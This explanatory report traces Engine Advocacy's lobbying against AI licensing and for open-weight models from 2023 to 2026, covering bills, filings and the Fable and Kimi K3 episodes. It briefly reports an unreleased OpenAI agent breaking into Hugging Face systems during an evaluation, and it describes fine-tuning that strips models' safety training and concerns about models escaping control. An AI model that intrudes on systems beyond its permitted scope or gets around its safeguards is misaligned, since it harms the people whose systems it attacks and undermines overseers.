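# Engine Advocacy's federal lobbying on AI licensing and open-source models

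## What is Engine, and what AI rules was it fighting over?

Engine is a small nonprofit organisation in Washington, D.C., that represents technology startups to government. It works on tax, patents, immigration, privacy and many other issues. In 2019 and 2020 it sent the Patent and Trademark Office comments on patent and copyright questions about artificial intelligence. Since 2023 it has also taken positions on rules for building and releasing AI models. It opposes requiring developers to get a government licence before building or releasing a model, and special restrictions on models that anyone can download and run.

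Engine grew out of a copyright fight. The Stop Online Piracy Act, introduced in Congress in October 2011, would have widened the government's powers against online infringement and, its opponents argued, burdened startups with legal costs. Stand Together's *Engine gives startups a voice in technology policy* dates Engine's founding to 2011, as does an older page on Engine's site. In Engine's *2023 Annual Report* (2023), executive director Kate Tummarello gives the year as 2012. The difference probably matters little, since the bill and its Senate companion collapsed in January 2012 and Engine treats that defeat as its beginning.

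Engine consists of two legal entities. Engine Advocacy is a 501(c)(4), the US tax category for social welfare organisations, which may lobby without a fixed limit. Engine Foundation, formerly the Engine Research Foundation, is a 501(c)(3) charity, which may lobby only a little. According to Engine's legal page, the charity does research, advises startups and runs public awareness campaigns, while Engine Advocacy pays for meetings with members of Congress and for action on particular bills. The two share people. Tummarello received $88,000 from Engine Advocacy in 2024 and $132,000 from related organisations, according to tax filings reproduced in ProPublica's *Engine Advocacy*.

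According to Engine's announcement of her appointment, Tummarello worked as a technology reporter in Washington and at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, before joining Engine in 2017 and becoming policy director in 2019. She took over from Evan Engstrom in 2020. Nathan Lindfors, who has written about AI for Engine since 2023, is the policy director. The 2024 filing, the latest on ProPublica, lists both in those posts. Engine had a staff of six at the end of 2023.

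Engine claims to work with thousands of startups, the "vast majority" of which can't afford a lobbyist or a trade association. It has no members in the ordinary sense. In its *Startup Policy Agenda* (2025), Engine distinguishes itself from trade associations and from investors with portfolios to protect, and concedes that no one can credibly speak for all of "Little Tech". Its six staff learn what founders think by talking to them, mainly for a weekly series of profiles, which covered 33 companies and organisations in 2023. Those profiles also supply many of the examples in Engine's AI filings, though some of the interviews date from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The profiles are decent evidence that small companies use AI in many different ways, but they don't show what founders in general think about licensing.

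### How a startup gets its AI

A startup can build a model, pay for access to someone else's, or adapt one that its developer has released openly. Engine (2024) told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency then studying open models, that some startups do more than one of these at once. Engine's positions on AI are based on this mix of approaches.

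Building an AI model is expensive. *Startups and AI policy*, a 2023 Engine post by Jung and Lindfors, puts the average seed-stage startup's budget at about $655,000 a year. (Seed-stage companies have already raised some outside money, so many founders have less.) Training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, cost upwards of $4 million, about six times that annual budget. Startups that do build models therefore tend to build small ones for a niche. UnaliWear, for example, makes a watch with a model that detects when its wearer has fallen, and the model has to distinguish a real fall from someone flopping into a chair.

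A startup that pays for access sends requests to a model on the developer's servers through an application programming interface, or API. In 2023 OpenAI charged six cents for roughly 750 words of output from GPT-4. The startup needs no expensive chips and can begin the same day, but it depends on a supplier that can raise the price or cut off the service. Jung and Lindfors add that rules meant for large developers may also harm their small customers.

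A startup that adapts an open model downloads it and usually fine-tunes it, or trains it a little further on the startup's own data. The startup still has to pay for computing and staff and deal with intellectual property and documentation, but it keeps its copy of the model even if the supplier stops offering it.

In *AI policy impacts startup competitiveness*, a post from early 2026, Engine said that most startups now build on another company's foundation model, a large general-purpose model that they either pay for or download. Engine cited no survey, but the cost of training such a model makes the claim easy to believe. The post describes an architect who draws floor plans with one startup's tool. That startup fine-tuned a model from a second startup, which works in construction and uses a third to store and tag its training data. A rule on model developers could raise prices or remove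 products for the businesses that depend on them. Engine therefore has a real but mostly indirect stake in AI licensing, since few of the companies it describes would ever train a model on the scale of GPT-4.

### What "licence" means in Engine's papers

Engine uses the word "licence" for several different things, and a careless reader could come away thinking that it writes about AI licensing constantly.

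Under AI licensing, a developer needs a government agency's permission to build or release some kinds of AI system. In *Comments of Engine Advocacy and the Center for American Entrepreneurship* (2023), a joint filing to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), Engine warned that a mandatory licensing scheme would create a "regulatory moat" around established companies.

A copyright licence is permission from the owner of a text, image or recording to use it, in this case as training data. Engine (2023) told the Copyright Office that startups could not feasibly license everything in a training set. It was still campaigning on the point in autumn 2026, with a brief in the litigation over OpenAI.

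Open models also come with licences, which are the terms that the developer attaches to the download. These might forbid commercial use, for instance. Engine mentioned such "license-based restrictions" to the NTIA in 2024. It also uses "licensing" to mean startups paying to use market leaders' models.

Engine uses "licensing requirements" to mean different things in different documents. In its 2023 annual report, the phrase refers to copyright licensing requirements, which Engine expected to hurt competition. On the AI page of its 2025 agenda, it refers to requirements to get government permission, which Engine lists alongside third-party audits as a compliance cost.

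### How AI licensing reached Congress

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed AI licensing to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, led the subcommittee. Altman proposed a new federal agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a company that failed to meet safety standards. He suggested the government might set the threshold by the computing power used to build a model, or by what the model could do, such as help someone create a new biological agent. He also told the senators that he did not want to slow down small startups or open-source projects.

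Not all the large companies agreed with him. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified at the same hearing, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

Altman's proposal alarmed supporters of open models despite his assurances. They thought a licensing regime would shut out many developers, Axios reported in February 2024. Engine and the Center for American Entrepreneurship had already responded in a July 2023 filing to the OSTP, which cited a Business Insider report on the proposal published the day of the hearing. The idea Engine first argued against in that filing came from a witness and was not part of any bill.

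Blumenthal and Hawley added detail to the idea on 8 September 2023 in their Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act, a one-page outline that still had no statutory text. They proposed an independent oversight body to run the licensing. Companies would have had to apply to it for a license if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. They would also have had to register information about their models, manage risks, test the models before deployment, control the quality and handling of their data, and report harmful incidents. The body could have audited companies that applied.

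Altman had spoken of a threshold below which nobody would need a licence, but Blumenthal and Hawley's outline set none for size, revenue or computing power. On a plain reading, a five-person company with a facial recognition product needed a licence just as OpenAI did. The senators also didn't address whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's general-purpose model has developed one of its own. A full bill could have settled both points, and the answers would have greatly affected how many of Engine's startups the scheme covered directly.

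### Open weights, and why officials worried about them

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Closed developers keep this file on their own servers and sell access to the model, while open-weight developers publish the file so that anyone can download the model, inspect it, modify it and run it on their own machines.

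"Open-source AI" is a related but stricter term for AI whose terms of use let others use, study, modify and share it. Some definitions also require the developer to disclose the training code and details of the data. Engine often uses the phrase for models released with little more than their weights.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible because other people then have copies. A company that sells access through an API sees every request and can refuse a customer, fix a fault, or withdraw the model. Once a company has published the weights, deleting the original file doesn't affect anyone else's copy. Users can ignore the company's updates and fine-tune the model to undo the training that taught it to refuse dangerous requests. Even firm supporters of openness accept this. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter with more than 200 signatories, argues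 against prohibiting open weights but concedes that, after release, the weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to selected researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly online. Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that June to ask how Meta had assessed the risk. The leak also shows how the arguments over licensing and openness are connected, because an agency can make a licence-holder monitor or recall its model only if the licence-holder still has some control over it.

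President Biden addressed the question in his executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. The order acknowledged that published weights could greatly benefit innovation, but warned that people could remove a model's safeguards. It did not limit release, and told the NTIA to study the matter and recommend what to do. Axios reported that officials were mainly worried about national security, because hostile actors could get hold of the models. Some in the industry saw the study as a first step towards restrictions. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz called the order's approach to open source "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies had bent the rules in their own favour.

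By the summer of 2026, Chinese developers had released strong open-weight models, and Engine's *Startup News Digest 07/31/26* (2026) told founders of a renewed debate over whether to restrict them. The digest also noted export controls affecting Anthropic's models, which have closed weights.

### Engine's main federal interventions on AI, 2023–2026

Leaving copyright aside, Engine's main approaches to Congress and federal agencies were these:

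- **12 June 2023:** comments to the NTIA on AI accountability.
- **June 2023:** a letter to congressional leaders, which Engine sent with other technology and small-business groups.
- **7 July 2023:** comments to the OSTP on a national AI strategy, with the Center for American Entrepreneurship.
- **27 March 2024:** comments to the NTIA on openness in AI.
- **2025:** the *Startup Policy Agenda*, for a new Congress and a new administration.
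- **October 2025:** comments to the OSTP on obstacles to AI innovation, which Engine summarised in its *Startup News Digest 10/31/25* (2025).
- **30 January 2026:** a new policy agenda and a playbook for startups, which Engine announced in its *Startup News Digest 01/30/26* (2026).
- **July 2026:** comments to the Federal Trade Commission on its proposed policy statement about AI and state law, for which the FTC had set a deadline of 31 July.

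## Why does Engine oppose licensing AI developers, and does its argument hold?

Engine argued against AI licensing to the federal government twice in the summer of 2023. The NTIA was studying how to hold AI developers accountable and had asked the public about possible requirements, including audits and licensing. Engine (2023), represented by a Stanford Law School clinic, replied on 12 June. On 7 July, Engine and the Center for American Entrepreneurship repeated the main passages almost word for word to the OSTP.

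In both filings Engine predicted that mandatory certification or licensing would give established AI companies a "regulatory moat". The prediction takes up one sentence in each, and a reader has to assemble the reasoning from the paragraphs around it. It runs roughly like this:

1. Much of the cost of complying with a rule is the same for a small company as for a large one.
2. Startups have little money to absorb that cost.
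3. Some startups therefore give up on building AI, and others pay more for the models they buy.
4. With fewer challengers, the established developers keep their market.

Engine noted that large companies have staff who deal with regulation, while at a startup the same few people do several jobs. A startup that raises its prices to cover legal costs may lose customers to a bigger firm. Ben Brooks, whose New York company PILOT runs group coaching online, said startups can also lose business when customers who face heavy regulation themselves cut the number of their suppliers, because they often keep the large ones.

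### A $100,000 licence

Engine did not estimate the cost of a licence in either filing, so the $100,000 used here is an invented figure for legal work, testing and staff time. The startup's budget comes from Engine's 2021 research, which found that the average seed-stage startup had about $55,000 a month, or $660,000 a year. The figure for the large developer is Google's spending on AI research and development, which Jung and Lindfors put at more than $31 billion in 2022.

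| | Seed-stage startup | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $660,000 | $31 billion |
| Every developer needs a licence | $100,000, or about 15% | $100,000, or about 0.0003% |
| Only developers above a threshold need one | Nothing directly | $100,000, or about 0.0003% |

If every developer needs a licence, the fee would equal nearly eight weeks of the startup's spending and less than two minutes of Google's. The figure for Google's budget is probably too high, since its parent company spent about that much on all its research and development in 2021, but the comparison would be much the same if the budget were a tenth as large. The argument doesn't require every developer to pay the same fee, since Google would have to pay about $4.7 billion to give up the same share of its budget as the startup.

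The result changes if the law exempts developers who use less than a certain amount of computing power and the startup falls below that threshold. Licensing would then raise its costs only by raising the price of other companies' models. If the startup spends a tenth of its budget on those models, a 1% price increase would cost it an extra $660 a year. The price would have to rise by about 150% for the startup to lose $100,000.

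Jung and Lindfors objected to thresholds in general, calling them a "crutch" for strenuous regulation. They argued that lawmakers add thresholds because they know small companies couldn't cope with the rule, and that growing startups then face obligations that today's large companies took on at a much later stage. This is a serious objection to a threshold based on revenue or staff, which might discourage a company from growing. It is weaker against a very high threshold based on computing power, because a company would need a great deal of money to reach it.

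High thresholds don't seem to have satisfied Engine, however. California's SB 1047 mainly targeted models that cost more than $100 million to train, and Engine still welcomed the governor's 2024 veto, judging by Engine's headline, *Veto of controversial AI bill opens door to better approaches*.

### How good is the evidence?

Few people would dispute that startups are short of money, but the exact figure Engine uses is less convincing. It predates the rush of investment into AI, yet Engine still used it in its 2025 agenda. It also describes the average startup across all industries, while a company that trains large models has usually raised far more.

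Engine relied mainly on privacy law to support its claim that compliance costs don't shrink with the size of the company. It told the NTIA that startups spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on their existing privacy obligations and up to $60,000 on each new law, which is more than a month's budget in the example above. These estimates apparently come from Engine's own research on state privacy laws, and they are plausible. But almost any company with an online product holds personal data, whereas a licence for AI developers would apply only to those who build models, or perhaps adapt them.

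Whether a licence would keep rivals out depends on the rival. A $100,000 fee would be a heavy burden for a startup that fine-tunes someone else's model, if the law treated it as a developer, but would matter little to a company about to spend tens of millions of dollars on training. Delay could do more harm than the fee, because a seed-stage startup would spend $330,000 during a six-month wait for approval, with nothing new to sell. This may be the strongest argument available to Engine, but Engine didn't raise it in its passages on licensing.

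Engine's evidence that regulation entrenches large companies is the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Engine told both agencies that the GDPR penalises smaller technology companies and has helped to set Europe back. Its source was one essay on Medium by Adam Thierer, a policy analyst. Even if Thierer is right, the GDPR is a poor comparison for licensing, because it covers companies of nearly every size and they don't generally need a regulator's permission to launch a product. So it gives some support to Engine's case against a broad rule for all AI developers, but little evidence about how a rule for a handful of them would work.

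Engine also cited a 2022 survey of more than 100 European startups and venture capital firms about the EU's draft AI Act. In both filings, it overstated the result by writing that over 100 of them predicted slower innovation. Elsewhere in its NTIA comments, Engine reported that 50% of those surveyed had expressed this concern, and that 16% of the startups would consider stopping development or leaving the EU. These were forecasts by companies with an interest in the outcome, made before anyone had to comply.

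### The case for licensing the largest developers

Engine's preferred remedies mostly apply after something has gone wrong. A regulator can fine a lender whose model discriminates, and the lender can compensate the people it turned down, but no court can undo an epidemic that someone started with a model's help. Arnold (2023) accepted in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that existing liability law would work well in some respects, but warned that AI could leave victims uncompensated.

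The threat of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to look for risks before releasing a model, as Axios argued in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). But a company can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of damages gives it little extra reason to prevent a disaster that would cost ten times its assets. An agency that had to approve models before release could require precautions against that disaster too, but only if its officials could recognise a dangerous model in advance, which would be hard.

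By September 2026, after several prominent cyber incidents, members of Congress were also discussing the danger that developers would lose control of their most advanced models, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). A licence for those models alone would spare nearly all the startups Engine describes. The moat argument is therefore fairly strong against a licence for every developer, or an outline with no threshold, such as Blumenthal and Hawley's, but much weaker against a licence for a few frontier companies.

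Engine could reply with an argument it made in early 2026 about state rules for the largest foundation models. It wrote that the costs of these rules "could be passed along to startups", and that mandatory audits and badly designed liability rules could also make models harder to get. The same reasoning would apply to a federal licence, and perhaps most of all to open models, which many startups use as a cheap source of AI. But Engine did not estimate how much prices would rise, and supporters of licensing have no American measurements to cite, because the United States has never licensed AI developers.

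Startups can also lose access to a model without a licensing law. In June 2026 the federal government imposed export controls on Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). In July Engine complained about such ad hoc decisions and asked for "clear, accountable policy processes". A licensing law with published criteria would be one such process, although Engine opposes licensing.

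### What Engine would do instead

Engine opposes licensing but not all regulation of AI. In 2023 it asked agencies to start with the laws they already enforce on civil rights, consumer protection and privacy, and to explain to companies how those laws apply to AI. If the government wanted new rules, Engine asked that they depend on how risky each use is. For example, it saw no reason to put facial recognition that helps an optician fit glasses through the same process as facial recognition that helps the police identify a suspect.

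This works less well for a general-purpose model, whose developer can't foresee all its uses. Colorado and California have tried something similar by regulating AI in "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs, housing and health. Engine objected in 2026 that such rules often cover harmless tools, and that the notices and impact assessments would initially cost tens of thousands of dollars. Those may be fair criticisms of the drafting, but they suggest that rules scaled to risk would bring many of the costs Engine expects from licensing.

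Engine preferred voluntary audits and certification with a safe harbour, meaning that a company that chose to have its system checked against a standard would get some legal protection in return. Engine pointed to existing examples in privacy and cybersecurity, including a 2018 Ohio law that gives businesses with a recognised security programme a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches. The NTIA went further in its final report, recommending that federal agencies require independent evaluations where needed.

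A careless developer can stay out of a voluntary scheme. Legal protection is also a weak incentive for a company that faces little legal risk. Engine has opposed making developers liable for what their customers do, and if it won that argument, fewer developers would have a reason to volunteer for an audit.

Some of Engine's other suggestions would impose no new duties. It asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to turn its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework into short materials for startups. In a 2024 letter to the House Science Committee, *Sept. 11 markup of significant AI legislation*, Engine backed one bill directing NIST to produce resources for small businesses and another giving researchers and startups access to computing power and data.

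Engine was more guarded about regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a product on a limited number of customers without meeting every rule. It pointed out that a startup eventually has to leave the sandbox, and won't enter one if it can't afford to comply with the ordinary rules afterward.

Engine still recommended safe harbours for AI in its 2024 agenda, but the AI page of its 2025 agenda doesn't mention them. On that page, Engine counted both licensing and audits as burdens and asked for "outcome-focused" rules that supplement existing law where needed.

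In March 2026 Engine endorsed the Small AI Innovators Empowerment Act, a House bill to commission a study of startups that work with AI. The study would cover funding, tax credits, acquisitions and the effect of regulation on the technologies startups use. Good research on that last subject would help test the moat argument, which still depends heavily on Engine's own figures.

Engine's main objection to making AI developers liable for customers' unlawful use of their tools is that developers would face expensive lawsuits over things they can't control. It explained this objection in 2026, before returning to liability that October in a post called *Getting liability questions right matters for startup innovation*.

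### One national rulebook

Since 2023 Engine has also wanted AI rules to be as uniform as possible across the country. By June 2023 ten states had passed their own comprehensive privacy laws, and Engine feared that states would do the same for AI. Engine counted more than 1,600 state AI proposals in the first months of 2026.

Uniform rules normally require pre-emption, meaning that federal law overrides state law. Goodwin's *Trump Administration Unveils Its AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) explains that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a pre-emptive AI law and for no new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI. The second request would seem to rule out the kind of new licensing agency Altman had proposed. Engine's *Startup News Digest 04/10/26* (2026) called for "clear, uniform rules that are feasible for startups" but did not endorse the White House plan, which Engine thought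 Congress was unlikely to adopt in full. Engine clearly favours a national framework but was less clear about which state laws Congress should override and what should replace them.

Engine opposed one attempt at uniformity, a policy statement the FTC proposed in the summer of 2026 on state laws that require developers to alter the "truthful outputs" of their models. Under the FTC's reading, a company that followed such a law might violate Section 5 of the FTC Act, the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Engine said this would put AI startups in an "untenable position".

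If a developer obeys a state order to adjust a model's answers, the FTC may accuse it of deceiving customers, but the state may penalise it for refusing. A large company can pay lawyers to work out which law prevails, but many startups have no lawyer on staff.

### Do the federal bills license anyone?

Of recent federal legislation, a 2025 bill from Senator Hawley came closest to licensing AI developers. It would have required developers of advanced AI to comply with a federal programme before deployment and to give the energy secretary their code, training data and model weights on request. Deploying a system without complying would have carried a fine of $1 million a day, according to Reason's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI."

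In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would require licences for independent auditors but not for AI developers. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would issue the licences, and frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor for regular audits, as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes. The auditor would judge whether a developer's precautions against catastrophic risk were adequate.

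The draft didn't give anyone the power to enforce the auditor's recommendations, but an aide to Trahan told Transformer that the final bill would. If an auditor could demand changes before a release, the developer would need something close to permission. The draft would also override, for three years, state laws on the development of AI models, but states could still regulate deployment.

By October, Obernolte and Trahan had a bill called the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic was circulating its own draft. Anthropic's draft would not require licenses. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the developers they evaluated could pay them. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack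 or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

Hashim judged Anthropic's draft AI bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act (*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026). Anthropic promised to revise the draft after safety advocates complained (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

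OpenAI, whose chief executive set off the argument about licensing in 2023, had also changed its position. In June 2026 it proposed that the government evaluate the most capable models but have no power to "approve or block deployments", Transformer reported. That makes it harder to believe that the largest developers want licensing to protect them from competitors, though they could still benefit from it without having asked for it.

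Engine appears to have taken no public position on these 2026 proposals. Its list of filings and statements has no entry on the Great American AI Act, the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft, and no title on its blog refers to them, although its newsletters may have mentioned them in passing. Engine's earlier positions would give it reasons both to support and to oppose the June draft, which combines some of the national uniformity it wants with the mandatory audits it opposes. Obernolte, who co-wrote that draft, also co-sponsored the startup study that Engine endorsed in March.

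## What does Engine want for open-source and open-weight models?

Engine gave its fullest account of open models in four pages of comments to the NTIA on 27 March 2024. It argued that openness makes it cheaper to start a company, helps researchers and can improve security, and that open models don't need separate rules.

Engine's claim about cost starts with computing power, which it called the largest expense in building AI. It told the NTIA that some AI startups spend more than 80% of the capital they have raised on computing power. The figure comes from a 2023 article by Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm of Ben Horowitz, who had attacked the treatment of open source in Biden's executive order. An investor in AI startups is in a good position to know what they spend, but it also has a financial interest in AI policy, and the figure covers only some startups. A startup that downloads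 a model avoids the cost of training it but still has to pay to run it.

Engine then wrote that open-source software had cut the cost of starting a software company by "multiple orders of magnitude", citing a report it had produced with the research arm of a technology trade association, and that openness in AI should do the same. But the largest open models, unlike ordinary software, don't run on a cheap server. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which requires at least eighteen 80-gigabyte AI chips. A startup with the $55,000 a month that Engine gives as the seed-stage average would probably pay a hosting company to run K3. Smaller open models suit Engine's argument better, because a startup that could never have afforded to train GPT-3 can now download a better model for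 free.

Engine offered no evidence for its points about research and security, but both are plausible because researchers can repeat experiments on a model they hold, and more people can look for its faults. Engine added that closed systems "are not a panacea for security", and an incident in July 2026 supports this. During an evaluation, an unreleased OpenAI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face said it used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to defend itself, according to the commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026). The incident shows that open models can help defenders, but it can't settle whether they help defenders more than attackers.

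### Neutrality is not an exemption

Engine asked the NTIA for rules "tailored to use, not segmented by 'open' or 'closed.'" A company that uses AI to discriminate by race breaks civil rights law whether the model is open or closed, so in Engine's view open models need no "special or additional rules". Engine's *AI Essentials* post on open source repeated the point in autumn 2024.

This is a request for neutrality. An exemption would excuse open developers from duties that closed developers still had. Two hypothetical laws illustrate the difference.

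Neutral wording in a law would not by itself give Engine's startups much protection, because a rule that applies to every developer can still amount to a ban on open release. Suppose a law required every developer to be able to withdraw a model from all its users within a day. OpenAI could comply by switching off access, but a developer that had published its weights could not.

Engine didn't discuss such a rule in its NTIA comments, but its other papers suggest that it cares about a law's effects as well as its wording. Engine (2024) wrote to California state senator Scott Wiener that his bill, SB 1047, would "especially restrict" open models by making developers certify safety before training and attaching steep penalties. Engine's *AI Essentials* post on foundation models similarly argues that open developers have more to fear from liability for misuse because they don't know who their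 users are.

Even supporters of open source can disagree about whether open developers can meet a neutral rule, as they did in California in 2026. GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs in seeking changes to the state's AI Transparency Act. They said its provisions on revoking licences conflict with open-source licences that are meant to be irrevocable. The Software Freedom Conservancy (2026) disputed this in a template letter for Californians to send their senators.

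If a law required a long technical report on every new model but exempted open developers, Engine should object by its own principle, since it told the NTIA that policymakers "should not favor one type of system". It would also have a practical reason to object, because it speaks for both open and closed developers. A startup that built a small specialised model and kept the weights private would have to write the report, while a rival that published its weights would not.

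Engine doesn't ask for an exemption for open models in its NTIA comments, its letter on SB 1047, or its 2024 and 2026 posts on open models. Its announcement of its March 2025 response to a request for ideas on the White House's AI Action Plan doesn't mention open models. The SB 1047 letter is the most telling, because Engine argued that the bill would hurt open models in particular and could easily have asked for an exemption. Engine instead asked legislators to defeat the bill, and later signed NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024). Engine seems to prefer a lighter rule for everyone, which also suits closed developers.

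Neutrality can also work against open developers. Choi's *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* argues that liability shouldn't depend on openness, and compares special treatment for open source to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that shielded charities from lawsuits over harm they caused. If Congress made all developers liable for certain kinds of misuse, Engine's principle would give open developers no grounds for special treatment. Engine avoids this problem by opposing that liability for both open and closed developers.

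### When a rule on use comes too late

Engine's example of racial discrimination flatters its case. The harder case, as with licensing, is a disaster that no court can undo.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its chances to prevent such a disaster. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. It also reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has more than 3 million downloads a month, which gives a sense of how fast weights spread.

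Researchers have had limited success in making safeguards harder to remove. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples could reverse these techniques. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best methods for making a model "unlearn" something dangerous withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is the few who are highly motivated.

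Filtering the training data looks more promising. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) describes removing dangerous material before training, which left the model with less dangerous knowledge for anyone to unlock afterward. This probably suits biology better than cybersecurity, where a model that can find flaws to fix them can also find them for an attacker.

In its post on open source, Engine conceded that misuse deserves attention but described the risks as "inherent to AI broadly and not specific to open-source systems". That is a fair description of the risk that a model will give dangerous help, but it leaves out the main thing a developer gives up by publishing the weights, which is the ability to stop the model from giving that help.

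The objection has become more pressing as open models have improved. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* put them less than a year behind the leading closed models, and the Singapore Consensus now puts the lag at "only several months". Fortune (2026) judged in June that V4, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, performed about as well as Anthropic's and OpenAI's models from February and March. If the lag stays that short, officials who spot a dangerous ability in a closed model will have a few months before anyone can download a model with a similar ability.

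### How much does one more open model add?

Defenders of open models reply that the right measure is marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do with other tools. The NTIA used this approach in its July 2024 report.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 amateurs attempt a cyberattack using search engines and existing AI models, and ten succeed. With a new open model, twelve succeed. The new model's marginal risk is two additional successes per 100 attempts, and an official who blamed it for all twelve would overstate the danger sixfold. If an equally capable model is already available for download, the marginal risk may be close to zero, and restricting the new one would deprive startups of a tool while improving safety very little.

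Engine made a rough version of this argument in *Openness in AI beneficial for startups, innovation*, which it published the week of its NTIA comments. It wrote that restricting American open models was the wrong answer to fears about bad actors "because other countries will continue to have open models." The rise of Chinese models since then has strengthened the argument. It is strongest against restrictions on a model that is no more capable than one already in circulation, and offers little defense of the first open model with a new and dangerous ability.

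The result also depends on what the new model is compared with. A closed model may be just as capable but refuse to help a would-be attacker, so its existence doesn't make an equally capable open model harmless. If five open models in a row each added two successes, the total would rise from ten to twenty, even though each release looked like a minor change from the one before.

Measuring marginal risk requires testing a model before release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes researchers adapting open-weight models for biological and cyber misuse and comparing the results with other open and closed models. It treats this worst-case testing as necessary before open-weight release, since a developer has to consider every version that other people might make. This creates some difficulty for Engine. Marginal risk is a good argument against restricting open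 models indiscriminately, but a government that took it seriously would want the most capable ones tested before anyone published the weights, which a rule that applies only to use can't require.

### Two closed models go offline

Engine's interest in access to models widened in 2026 after the government cut off two closed ones. On 12 June, the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released earlier that week. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company disabled both models for all customers, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

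Chow (2026) writes in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards. Anthropic said the directive didn't specify the security concern. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) also quoted the company as saying the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in statute.

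Engine responded in late July with *Predicable, consistent policy and open source key to startup competitiveness*. It complained that the models had been offline for "almost three weeks", which matches the news reports, and that this had disrupted organisations using them. It added that some observers thought the government had overreacted, because other companies' models on the market raised the same concerns.

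The shutdown supports arguments both for and against open models. A startup that had built its product on Fable lost access to the model overnight, whereas one running a downloaded model would have carried on. Fortune (2026) reported in early July that many more American companies were now talking about open models, and that the most capable ones were Chinese. But the government could take Fable offline within hours only because Anthropic had kept the weights. If officials had found the same weakness in an open model, nobody could have withdrawn it.

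### Kimi K3 and the calls for a ban

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and published the weights ten days later, according to *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026). *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) described it as the largest open-weight model so far. Engine wrote that Kimi K3 came close to the performance of the leading American laboratories.

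Engine also described K3's licence as open, "generally meaning anyone is free to download, modify and innovate with it". That slightly overstates the licence's openness, because Moonshot requires businesses that use K3 on a large scale to buy a commercial licence, according to *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026). A small startup may never reach that scale, but Engine had warned the NTIA that such restrictions can make a model less useful.

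Stan (2026) reported in *White House* that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House OSTP, accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and secretly copying abilities from Anthropic's Fable. Fable had been on sale for a total of less than three weeks before K3 appeared, which would have left little time for large-scale copying but doesn't rule it out.

Officials considered sanctions on Chinese laboratories, security warnings and new restrictions on American companies that host Chinese models, according to the newsletter This Week in Startups, which summarised an Axios report. The newsletter described an outright ban as probably unlikely. Restrictions on hosts could hurt startups almost as much as a ban, since few startups could run a model of K3's size themselves.

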